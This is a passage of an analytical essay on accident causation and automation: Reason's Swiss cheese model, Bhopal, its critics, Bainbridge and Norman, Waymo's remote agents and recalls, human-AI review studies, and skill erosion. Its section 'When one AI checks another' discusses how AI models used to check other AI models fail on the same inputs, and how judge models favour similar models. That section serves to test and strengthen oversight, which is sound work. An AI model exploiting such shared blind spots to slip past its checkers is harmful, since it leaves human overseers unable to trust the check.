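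Reason borrowed a scale for such responses from Ron Westrum, who studied how organisations treat unwelcome information. Some deny the problem, for example by dismissing the whistleblower. Others repair it locally, by disciplining an operator or modifying one machine. The most effective treat it as a sign of a wider problem and reform the system. Reform depends on information, and Reason thought most companies collected the wrong kind. Accident reports arrive after the harm, and audits of unsafe acts usually reach only supervisors. He wanted senior managers to receive regular reports on latent conditions, but rarely found a company that produced them.

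He had some evidence that such information matters. A 1983 study by Kjellén compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise alike. The quality of their safety information ranked second among the differences between them, behind top managers' concern with safety. The finding is a correlation, and managers who care about safety presumably also build better information systems.

Staff will report their mistakes only if they trust the people who read the reports. Reason cited a judgement that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. A company that punishes every lapse will stop hearing about them. He therefore called for a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. His most practical objection to the person approach was that blame deprives managers of the information they need to find latent conditions.

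### The arithmetic of the holes

In the Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice with holes in it. Active failures open some of the holes, and latent conditions open others, either by provoking errors or by leaving a lasting gap, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up for a moment.

Reason attached no numbers to the picture, so the calculation here is only an illustration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layered defences fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. Suppose a plant unloads solvent from tankers. A technician checks the hose, an operator watches the pressure, a supervisor confirms the valve settings and an emergency crew stands by. Each defence fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together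 one time in 10,000. With a hundred dangerous faults a year, the plant can expect one accident a century.

Now suppose each defence's one-in-ten failure rate is only an average. A staffing cut leaves one shift in ten short-handed, and on those shifts each defence fails half the time. On the other shifts each fails one time in eighteen, which keeps the average at one in ten. The chance that all four fail is now about 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or one in 160, and almost all of it comes from the short-handed shifts. The plant can expect an accident about every nineteen months. An inspector who examined each defence separately would find nothing to explain the difference.

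| Situation | Chance that every defence fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent defences | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four defences, one shift in ten short-handed | 1 in 160 |
| The same, with a fifth defence of the same kind | 1 in 320 |
| The same four, with half as many short-handed shifts | 1 in 320 |
| The same four, with practice that halves the operator's failures on every shift | 1 in 320 |
| The same four, with no short-handed shifts | 1 in 105,000 |

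If the defences failed independently, adding a fifth defence would make an accident ten times less likely. Here it only halves the risk, whereas full staffing makes an accident more than 600 times less likely. The case for changing the organisation is strongest in a situation like this, where one decision has weakened every defence at once. But halving the number of short-handed shifts reduces the risk no more than training the operator does, so a plant that cannot afford full staffing would have to compare the costs of the two. The result also depends on how often the defences fail on short-handed shifts. If each failed only one time in five on those shifts, with the same overall average failure rate, all four would fail together about one time in 4,600, and the staffing cut would matter much less.

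Bhopal had a shared cause of this kind. As Leveson describes it, demand fell after 1981, and Union Carbide pressed the local managers to reduce losses without telling them how. They halved the maintenance and operating staff and abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the pipe washing that let water into the tank. The man who should have fitted the safety disk had not turned up for his shift. To save money, the managers also switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, raised the temperature alarm from 11 to 20 degrees to match, and stopped recording the temperature. The savings did not cause every safety failure. The water curtain meant to knock down escaping gas reached 40 to 50 feet, but the gas came out at 108 feet.

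The plant also lost skill. Its first operators had the equivalent of two years of college chemistry or chemical engineering and six months of company training. As losses mounted, many skilled workers left for more secure jobs, and the plant either did not replace them or hired unskilled people. Much of the skill at Bhopal was lost through these departures rather than through disuse, so practice for the remaining staff would have restored only part of it.

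Leveson (2010), in *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events*, objected that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins grants that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he does not count this against the model. He is right about Reason's theory, in which a single decision at the top can weaken several defences. But the drawing of the model shows separate slices with nothing connecting them, so a manager who knows only the drawing may well respond to Bhopal by adding another barrier.

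### What the critics find missing

Sidney Dekker's *Field Guide* (2002), a handbook for accident investigators, recommends the cheese analogy for thinking about how much effort safety takes. But Dekker notes that the analogy does not explain what the holes consist of, why they are there, why they move or how they line up, so investigators have to work that out for themselves.

The vagueness has practical effects. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey in which Thomas Perneger showed the bare drawing to health professionals who considered themselves comfortable with the model. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole a failure, but only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Half thought the arrow through the slices led to an error instead of an accident.

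Larouzee and Le Coze reply that a loose picture lets people from different professions discuss safety together. They quote Reason's view that no crucial experiment could refute the model, which he had never intended to be scientific at that level. This is a fair defence of the model as a teaching aid, but it also means that the model cannot serve as evidence that spending on latent conditions prevents more accidents than spending on operators.

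Dekker also argues that real defences change, because they can support or erode one another. In a later tribute to Reason, he adds that the model leaves out how an organisation gradually drifts towards danger. His *Field Guide* illustrates this kind of drift with Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had found heat damage to the rocket's rubber seals after earlier flights and judged it acceptable each time, and every safe return made it easier to accept the damage again.

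It is unfair to call Reason's model static, because he described the holes as constantly opening, closing and moving, and his account of production pressure explains why they tend to grow. But he had no way to tell how far an organisation had drifted. Doctors have kept using the original model anyway. *Hot cheese*, which offers a more flexible version, acknowledges that the use of Reason's model has been growing because the metaphor is so clear.

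Dekker's tribute contains a better example of how defences interact. Some hospitals tried to prevent medication errors by protecting nurses from interruptions while they prepared drugs. The nurses worked in a structure like a phone booth or wore bright vests marked "do not disturb". Dekker gives no figures, but he says this made interruptions more likely, because colleagues on a busy ward could now find the nurses easily. His example challenges the tanker calculation's assumption that an extra defence may be of little use but can never do harm.

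According to Larouzee and Le Coze, perhaps the most popular criticism of the Swiss cheese model is Erik Hollnagel's. He calls the model linear because it adds causes together in one direction and leaves out how causes and effects act on each other. Dekker agrees, and Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, goes further. She considers the model a redrawn version of Herbert Heinrich's 1931 domino model, in which a worker's unsafe act is one in a row of dominoes, each knocking over the next. Leveson thinks the Swiss cheese model puts the same stress on operators' errors and appears to leave out design errors.

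Hopkins answers that the domino model and Reason's model use different ideas of cause. A falling domino is sufficient to topple its neighbour. When one of Reason's barriers fails, the next one normally holds, so each failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient. Hopkins also points out that no unsafe act by the crew contributed to the loss of either *Challenger* or *Columbia*, and that Reason's 1997 diagram allows for this with a path from the organisation to the defences that bypasses the operators. Hopkins has the better case on these points. Reason named designers among the main sources of latent conditions as early as 1990.

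Leveson's account of Bhopal is harder to answer. Hopkins treats each failed barrier as a "but-for" cause, one without which the accident would not have happened. But Leveson argues that the plant was in such poor condition that even if the worker had fitted the safety disk, something else would have caused a release on another day. A similar leak had occurred the year before. So the missing disk was necessary for the release that night, but perhaps not for a disaster at Bhopal. An investigator could correct one but-for cause after another and leave the plant almost as dangerous as before. Reason would have called that tokenism, so he and Leveson disagree less about what to repair first than her criticism suggests.

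In more recent writing, Dekker goes further and doubts the value of studying past accidents at all, arguing that nobody can know enough about the past to predict the next accident. Hopkins replies that prevention does not require prediction, only finding changes that would have stopped the last accident and will probably make similar ones rarer. Larouzee and Le Coze suspect that part of the quarrel is commercial, since several safety experts sell advice based on their own models, and Reason and Wreathall also had a consulting company.

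### Organisations that seldom fail

Reason wanted to learn from successes as well as disasters. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley had studied the American air traffic control system, a Californian power company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. All did dangerous work under time pressure and almost never failed catastrophically. They became the standard examples of the *high-reliability organisation*, one that does hazardous work with far fewer serious accidents than expected.

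As Reason summarises the findings, these organisations change their chain of command as the danger changes. On a quiet day, senior staff give the orders and people follow standard procedures. When the work speeds up, the same people defer to whoever has the relevant skill. If a controller has an unusually large number of aircraft on the screen, colleagues and supervisors gather round, watch, silently point out any danger they see, and leave when the traffic eases. For a clearly defined emergency, everyone has a rehearsed role. In a later article, Reason writes that control passes to the experts on the spot in emergencies as well as in busy periods.

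High-reliability organisations treat people's adjustments to changing events as one of their main safeguards, whereas most managers try to reduce variation in what their staff do. These organisations expect errors and train staff to notice and recover from them. They keep rehearsing familiar failures and try to imagine new ones. When something goes wrong, they look for a general reform instead of a local repair.

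The researchers chose these organisations because they were successful. Without similar organisations that failed for comparison, it is difficult to tell which habits matter. In 1990 Reason thought it too early to know whether a company could adopt such habits from the start or had to develop them over many years of dangerous work. Ten years later he recommended some of them to medicine, but noted that even the civilian examples employed many former military staff, who were used to clear, shared goals. Few hospitals have a workforce with that background.

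An organisation also needs to have an expert before it can pass control to one. Air traffic controllers direct aircraft all day, so their skills are fresh when traffic gets heavy. At the chemical plant, the operator would still have opened the valve too far even if the shift manager had given her complete authority over the column. Reason's prime examples of the system approach are organisations that practise a great deal.

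### When one AI checks another

Software companies can now build layered defences out of AI, with one model to write the code, another to defend it and a third to attack it. The danger is again that a shared cause could make all the layers fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces this problem to an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers worked independently from one specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

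AI models have the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote code for 224 problems. Code from different models tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. The paper also cites research which found that, across many pairs of models, errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

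*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the Swiss cheese model to methods for making AI systems safe. It argues that developers need several methods because no single one is reliable enough, and examines whether those methods would fail in the same circumstances. If they would, a developer could add more methods and gain little, like the plant that bought a fifth defence.

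A person who reviews code at the end of such a chain sees that two models agree. She cannot tell whether the code is correct or both models missed the same error, and more skill at reviewing would help only if she could find the error without them. The people who chose the models could find out more easily, by planting 1,000 known errors and counting how many each model misses and how many both miss. If each misses 100, independent models would both miss about 10. If both miss 60, the second model catches only 40 of the 100 errors that got past the first, and the company should look for a checker that misses different errors.

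## The case for redesigning the automation or removing the human fallback

A company can "redesign the system" by changing its staffing and budgets or by changing the machine. At the hypothetical chemical plant, the control program's corrections masked a drifting sensor until the program could no longer compensate. The owners could have bought a program that displayed its growing corrections, which would have made the operator's job easier, or one that shut the column down safely by itself, so that her skill at rescuing it no longer mattered.

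### Automation that keeps people informed

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that poor feedback was the real cause of accidents that critics blamed on too much automation. Autopilots could take over ordinary flying, but they could not handle every abnormality, and they gave the crew almost no information about what they were doing. Norman thought designers should make them either less intelligent or more intelligent.

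One of his cases was the 747 flight from Taipei whose autopilot hid the loss of power in one engine. Another was a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. The flight engineer noticed that one tank was losing fuel, although all three engines were drawing from a different tank. He didn't know why but told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

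Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft approaching Cape Cod became incapacitated, and possibly died, and stopped answering his first officer. The first officer did not take over, because the captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever answered and often flew low. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

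Norman then asked readers to imagine one captain who hands control to an autopilot and another who hands it to a first officer. For both captains, the flying is now automatic. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably say so, and the crew would start looking for the cause.

The Cape Cod crash supports Norman's claim that a lack of feedback can be deadly even without automation. It also weakens his comparison, since the first officer in that crash had a human colleague who told him nothing. Norman had not yet tested the comparison in an experiment, but he did take part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer in the replay missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. The information was in the cockpit both times, so putting a reading where people can see it does not ensure that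 they notice it.

Designers tend to leave feedback out because the automation works without it. When they add it, they often give each instrument its own alarm with a single threshold, and the crew gets a confusing mass of warnings. Norman thought any competent programmer could write a warning for one known problem, such as a leaking tank, but nobody knew how to build a machine that would detect any odd trend and report it without becoming a nagging "back-seat driver".

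Better feedback would help the chemical plant's operator mainly by giving her time. If the program reported an hour early that it was correcting more than usual, she could have the sensor replaced and might never need to touch the valve. If she had to take over, she would know more about the state of the column but would be as out of practice at controlling it by hand as before.

### Dividing the work

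Engineers long used a "Fitts list", named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, to help decide what to automate. It sets out what machines do better and what people do better. Bainbridge, citing other writers, objected that giving each task to whichever does it best ignores how the two work together and how the operator keeps her skill and motivation. If the computer gets steady regulation and the operator gets improvisation, for example, the computer does all the routine work that would have prepared her to improvise.

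Another human strength on the list is that people's performance declines gradually instead of stopping. Bainbridge warned engineers not to copy this, which is why she wanted automation to fail obviously. If the computer also makes decisions at a rate and by methods people can follow, an operator who disagrees with the result can trace the steps back to find where the disagreement began.

Bainbridge recommended that computers meant to catch human errors check the effects of actions rather than the order of steps, except where the order really matters. Checking the resulting pressure, for example, lets an operator use a safe method that a rule requiring valve A to be closed before valve B would block. She also noted that people controlling a process by hand often see the results within seconds and correct their own mistakes, but may miss the same kinds of mistake when setting up automatic equipment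 without that feedback.

Bainbridge was less sure about computers that give advice. People who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the sequence themselves, and they get no practice at thinking. In one experiment she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit, which suggests that help is most useful when there is a lot to do. Even a very clear display might lead people to remember less, because they remember information better when they have had to think about it. Her suggestions are sensible, but she had no trial showing that operators who worked this way kept their skill.

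Companies may not get as far as redesigning their automation. In *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine innovation staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which plans autonomous operations around its aircraft by 2050. The staff put full automation first, tested the technology on site and left questions about workers' roles until later. The study is small and covers only one airport, but if other companies work in the same order, they will choose a supplier's machine before asking what the person working beside it should do.

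### Cars without a driver

Norman accepted that equipment would need no operator, and therefore no feedback, if it never failed and could handle every situation. In a later essay about cars, he argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete. He wrote that requiring a trained driver to sit ready to take over is unwise, though it sounds sensible, because drivers stop paying attention after hours in which nothing happens. One solution is to build a car that does not need a driver.

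The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury. The reduction was greatest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, and smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against 169.

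The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, adjusted for the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. An insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses this by including a comparison with human drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those drivers across 25 million miles. Waymo says its cars have not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. The company analyses its own figures, but it uses published methods and lets anyone download the data.

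These are strong results for driving without a standby driver, but they do not show how much one would help or hurt, because nobody compared the same cars with and without one. The crash figures also describe the cars and their remote assistance agents together. The agents answer a car's questions and make suggestions but do not steer it. Waymo had about 70 of them on duty in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

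It is unclear how much the cars depend on this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies, found that all of them refused to say how often their agents step in. The companies said their cars would reject dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

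### When every car needs help at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested the arrangement. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than agents could answer them, and some waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service.

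A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 agents serve 1,000 cars and each request takes half a minute, so the agents can answer 40 a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute and the agents are idle more than half the time. If a blackout then makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, because 400 cars make the 40 requests a minute that the agents can answer. The other 600 stand still, each waiting about 15 minutes for help.

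Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Reason's terms, the failure was a latent condition, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as an early precaution and had not adapted them to the size of its fleet. Part of its remedy was technical, giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions on their own.

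The blackout also showed that stopping may be safe for one robotaxi but not when a whole street of them does it. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might require moving another first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could get in the way in an earthquake or a fire.

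Some failures don't make the car stop. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem recurred, with eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways everywhere. It was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A new recall covered all 4,488 vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

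None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not count in the crash statistics, which exclude freeways anyway. A car can have an excellent crash record on city streets and still be unready for roadworks at freeway speed. Waymo has brought back the standby human for this unsolved part of the job. It will keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

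### Whether a person improves on a strong AI

When an AI makes judgements instead of driving, researchers can compare it directly with a person who uses it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54.

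Newer studies of people checking AI output found small gains at best. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the humans were right on 8.9 per cent of items, which limits what the humans could add. That limit is hard to approach because reviewers can also overrule correct answers. Suppose the AI is right on 850 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer could correct 89 of its 150 errors. If she catches half of those 89, she improves accuracy only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 45 of the 850 correct answers, or roughly one in twenty.

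Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. They saw considerable room for people and AI to correct each other, but the methods they tried for combining human and AI judgements did little better on average than the better of the two alone. People with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice. An employer who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement and not notice that the human check had weakened.

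*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically when a person and an AI together should outperform either alone. As the AI improves, it passes one threshold where it is good enough to help the person and another where it is good enough to replace her. The pair can do better than either alone only if the first threshold comes before the second, and only while the AI's ability lies between them. The gap between the thresholds narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. A doctor who has examined the patient can therefore add more to an AI's reading of a scan than a doctor who has seen only the scan.

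These results are a good reason not to add a human checker by habit when the AI is clearly stronger. They are less informative about a human fallback, because the experiments measure accuracy while the AI is working, and average accuracy gives harmless and fatal errors the same weight. If a hospital's AI goes down for a day, the relevant comparison is between an unaided doctor and no one doing the work.

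### What has to be true before the operator can go

Removing the fallback requires a state in which the system can stop without harm, failures that are easy to detect, and automation that can handle most unusual cases. The second requirement is easy to underestimate. In the solvent column example, there are two failures a year and a safe stop costs £100,000. Each failure the shutdown device missed would cost £5 million, because nobody would be standing by. If the device catches 95 per cent of failures, the expected cost is 2 × (0.95 × £100,000 + 0.05 × £5 million), or £690,000 a year, compared with £560,000 a year for keeping a practised operator. Removing the operator is cheaper only if the device catches more than about 96 per cent of failures. At 98 per cent, the expected cost falls to £396,000 a year.

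| Work | Can it stop safely? | Are failures easy to detect? | Can it handle unusual cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent column that is cheap to stop | Yes | Mostly, if a separate sensor triggers the shutdown | Mostly, because it does one job in a closed vessel |
| Robotaxi on city streets | Usually, but not when a whole fleet stops at once | Not always | Most of them, with remote help |
| Robotaxi on freeways | Less easily, because of the speed of traffic | No, as the closed-lane incidents showed | Not yet |
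| Airliner in flight | No | Not always | No |
| AI that drafts code or medical notes | Only if the work can wait or staff can still do it | No, because a wrong draft can read as well as a right one | Varies by task |

The column comes closest to meeting all three conditions, which fits Bainbridge's advice to shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap. The airliner is furthest from meeting them because it has to keep flying until it lands. Anyone can switch off AI drafting, but the work then goes back to the staff, and if they have forgotten how to do it, stopping is no longer safe.

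A large fleet gives engineers more examples of unusual cases to learn from. Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week in early 2026, so its engineers could expect a situation that arises once in a million miles about four times a week, while a single driver might never meet it. But collecting examples does not guarantee that a fix will work. In 2025, Waymo updated its software to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the fix worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fleet was also growing, so this does not prove that the fix was useless.

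### The people who remain

Removing the operator leaves the system dependent on the people who design and maintain it. Bainbridge opened her paper with a remark by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated systems need people for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". Those people can lose skill too. An engineer gets little practice with faults when maintaining a shutdown device that operates once in five years. If the people who wrote the device's software have left, their replacements may know the software only from documents.

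A defender of full automation can answer that engineers usually have time to think, test their work and ask colleagues. Bainbridge observed that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Moving difficult decisions from the control room to the design office is a real gain. But a software mistake affects every car that runs the software, while a driver's mistake affects only one. Both of Waymo's recalls in November covered the whole fleet. A good fix can also reach every car, and Waymo had already corrected the other fault, in which cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals, before it filed the recall.

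Remote agents, by contrast, are still operators. An agent who serves dozens of cars gets regular practice, while a standby driver may wait months for a single take-over. But as the cars improve, they will need help less often, and mostly with stranger problems. The agents would then be in the same position as Bainbridge's operators, and their employer would have to pay for the practice that the job no longer provides. Outsiders cannot tell how close that point is, because the companies keep their intervention rates secret.

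## The case that neither remedy lasts without the other

People kept in reserve to take over when automation fails need practice, and managers decide whether to pay for it. Those managers also depend on skilled staff to notice problems and report them. If both are true, a company that pays only for skill, or only for organisational reform, may lose the benefit over time. James Reason, whose work supplies much of the case for reforming organisations, moved towards this view after a death in a Nottingham hospital.

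### The last two doctors

In January 2001 an 18-year-old man who had largely recovered from leukaemia came to Queen's Medical Centre for chemotherapy. His treatment included one drug for injection into the spine and another, vincristine, for injection into a vein. A junior doctor injected the vincristine into his spine, where it usually causes irreversible nerve damage. Staff quickly discovered the mistake and tried to limit the harm, but the patient died just over three weeks later.

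Reason retells the case in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. The hospital had many defences against this error, including rules that the two drugs come in separate packages and be injected on separate days. But the patient often missed appointments, so someone had tried to help by putting both syringes in one package. He and his grandmother turned up unexpectedly on a quiet afternoon. By five o'clock the ward sister had gone home, and no senior doctor was close enough to step in.

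That left two junior doctors, each of whom overestimated what the other knew. The one who gave the injection wanted experience giving spinal injections and did not know what vincristine would do. His supervisor had been in the post for three days and should not have been doing clinical work yet, but nobody else seemed to be available. The supervisor read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose, but not where it should be injected. When his colleague questioned injecting vincristine into the spine, the supervisor misunderstood the question.

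Reason did not think the supervisor was careless, because a new doctor could reasonably assume that so many safeguards would not all fail at once. But the case also showed him a limit of the system approach. However many gaps a hospital closes in its safeguards, some will remain, and nurses and junior doctors, who cannot change the pharmacy's rules or the staff rota, will encounter them. He wanted to give them something they could use immediately on the ward.

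A vincristine syringe with a different connector would have been a better remedy for this error, because it would have protected the patient whatever the two doctors knew. Both syringes fitted the spinal needle, and a report for the government's Chief Medical Officer had already recorded 14 similar accidents in Britain since 1985. Reason's proposal is more useful against dangers that nobody has yet removed through design.

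### Rating a situation before acting

Reason proposed teaching front-line staff "error wisdom", the ability to recognise a situation in which mistakes are likely and, where possible, to step back or get help. It differs from the skill of giving an injection or controlling a chemical column by hand. He pictured three buckets, which fill up with what he called "brown stuff":

- *Self* covers the person's own state, such as tiredness, inexperience or bad news at home.
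- *Context* covers interruptions, missing equipment, shift changes and lack of time.
- *Task* covers how easily the work itself leads to mistakes. For example, people tend to forget steps near the end of a job, especially once they have achieved its main purpose.

Staff rate each bucket from 1 to 3, so the total runs from 3 to 9. Reason suggested proceeding with caution at about 5, being very wary at about 7, and not going ahead at 9 if there is a choice. The supervisor in Nottingham could fairly have given himself 3 and the context 3. Even if he had thought the injection was routine and scored it 1, the total would have been 7. The method's main attraction is that he could have reached that number without knowing anything about vincristine.

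Its weakness is that the alarm may sound too often. Reason wanted people to take notice at any total of 6 or more. Three ratings from 1 to 3 can combine in 27 ways, and 17 of them reach that total. If every combination were equally common, the alarm would sound 63 per cent of the time. Nurses on a short-staffed ward might get a high score on every shift and learn to ignore it. Reason accepted that full buckets do not guarantee a mistake, but he had no count of how often high scores come before one.

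He did have two examples of people who stepped back, both from observations of one type of heart operation on newborn babies. One surgeon learned beforehand that a baby had a rare arrangement of coronary arteries, which he had never repaired successfully, and asked a colleague with a better record to operate. In another operation, a nurse's count showed that a swab was missing, but the surgeon ignored her warnings. After ten minutes, she refused to pass him any more instruments. He then looked for the swab and found it had been pressing on an artery. The nurse knew something was wrong because of the count, an organisational safeguard, but the count would not have helped the baby if she had given way.

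In 2005 Britain's National Patient Safety Agency set up a course for nurses based on the three buckets. The nurses mostly liked it, although some said it went against a culture of "ploughing on". Reason reports their opinions but does not report any change in the number of patients harmed. He insists that a single course would achieve little, because mental skills, like technical ones, need practice and refreshing, and that the programme would fade without support from managers.

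Reason's model was an Australian company, Western Mining Corporation. Supervisors there asked workers every day about occasions when they had stopped to think before acting, and reported the answers at weekly management meetings. Managers acted on the cases that mattered more widely and told the workers what they had done. One person at head office ran the scheme full-time. This attention gives workers an incentive to stop and think. Without it, they would lose time and get no thanks. According to Aerossurance's *Back to the Future*, Reason's follow-up to his 1997 book on organisational accidents also deals with the error wisdom of people who are the last line of defence.

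### How good nurses hide bad systems

Skilled staff can also make an organisation worse at learning. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation in nursing. Of the 194 failures recorded, 166 were problems such as missing supplies, wrong information or broken equipment, and the rest were errors.

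For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. When they needed help, they tended to ask someone they were close to rather than the person best placed to remove the cause, and did so for 42 per cent of the problems. Only 7 per cent of their responses drew attention to the cause, and Tucker and Edmondson included even a brief word to the department responsible in that figure.

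One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever supplied it didn't find out about the shortage. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with failures like this. At that rate, 15 nurses on duty together spend about one nurse's full shift working around the hospital's faults.

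The most experienced nurses were especially good at this, according to the Harvard Gazette (2002), which quotes Tucker saying there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". A latent condition can therefore survive because the staff are competent. Most of the nurses who discussed working around obstacles found it gratifying. Training that made them more resourceful could hide even more problems from managers, unless the hospital also gave them time and a place to report what they had fixed.

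The percentages don't show how much harm the hidden faults caused. Reporting also takes time, and some problems, such as a missing pillow, can be too minor to investigate, so some of the quick fixes were probably the right response. But the hospitals had good reputations, and Tucker and Edmondson found much the same pattern in all nine.

### Blame, reform, heroes, and blame again

Reason used the nurses' workarounds to explain why he expected health care to move in a circle. In the 1990s most hospitals blamed individuals for errors. Reports such as *To Err is Human*, published by the US Institute of Medicine in 1999, then turned attention to the system. Because systems change slowly, he thought hospitals would meanwhile encourage front-line staff to spot and deal with dangers themselves. These staff would come to be seen as heroes, and their local fixes would hide the system's weaknesses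 again.

Reason predicted that after some well-publicised accidents, managers, lawyers and patients' families would turn against "bad" doctors and nurses. Hospitals would then restrict what staff could do by writing more procedures and buying more automation, which he thought would move errors elsewhere instead of eliminating them. The person approach would return in a milder form, and the cycle would start again.

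He admitted that the later stages were speculative, and he hoped the swings would get smaller until the person and system approaches worked "cooperatively rather than competitively". He explained what pushes a hospital from each stage to the next, but said much less about what would shrink the swings, beyond organisations learning from experience. A hospital that wanted to shrink them faster could start by looking for the fault behind each heroic rescue.

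### A training policy that nobody enforced

Skill programmes can also fail unnoticed while everything is going well. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm bought software to track its clients' buildings, machinery and cars, whose falling value had to be recorded one way for the clients' accounts and another for tax. Doing this by hand was slow and complicated. The software did the calculations and produced reports that looked just like the official tax forms.

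The firm had some idea of the danger. It appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, and the software could explain its calculations. But managers encouraged the other accountants to take courses without requiring it, and never tested their skills. The accountants rarely looked at the software's explanations. One often stopped listening during the internal training, and another copied the software's suggested answers into her replies to the tax agency, but nothing went wrong for seven years.

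In 2015 the managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's computing. They did not realise how much their staff relied on the old program. The one accountant with up-to-date training disliked the decision and left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. The old software had made an adjustment automatically, and nobody was making it any more. "We kind of didn't even know", one accountant said of the missing step. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier.

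Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two feedback loops. An accountant who relies on the software stops paying attention and loses skill, so the work becomes harder to do by hand and the software harder to give up. Meanwhile, the firm gets more work done without visible mistakes, so managers see no reason to enforce the training. Because the software was reliable, the loss of competence stayed hidden, whereas in the nurses' hospitals competent people hid the system's faults.

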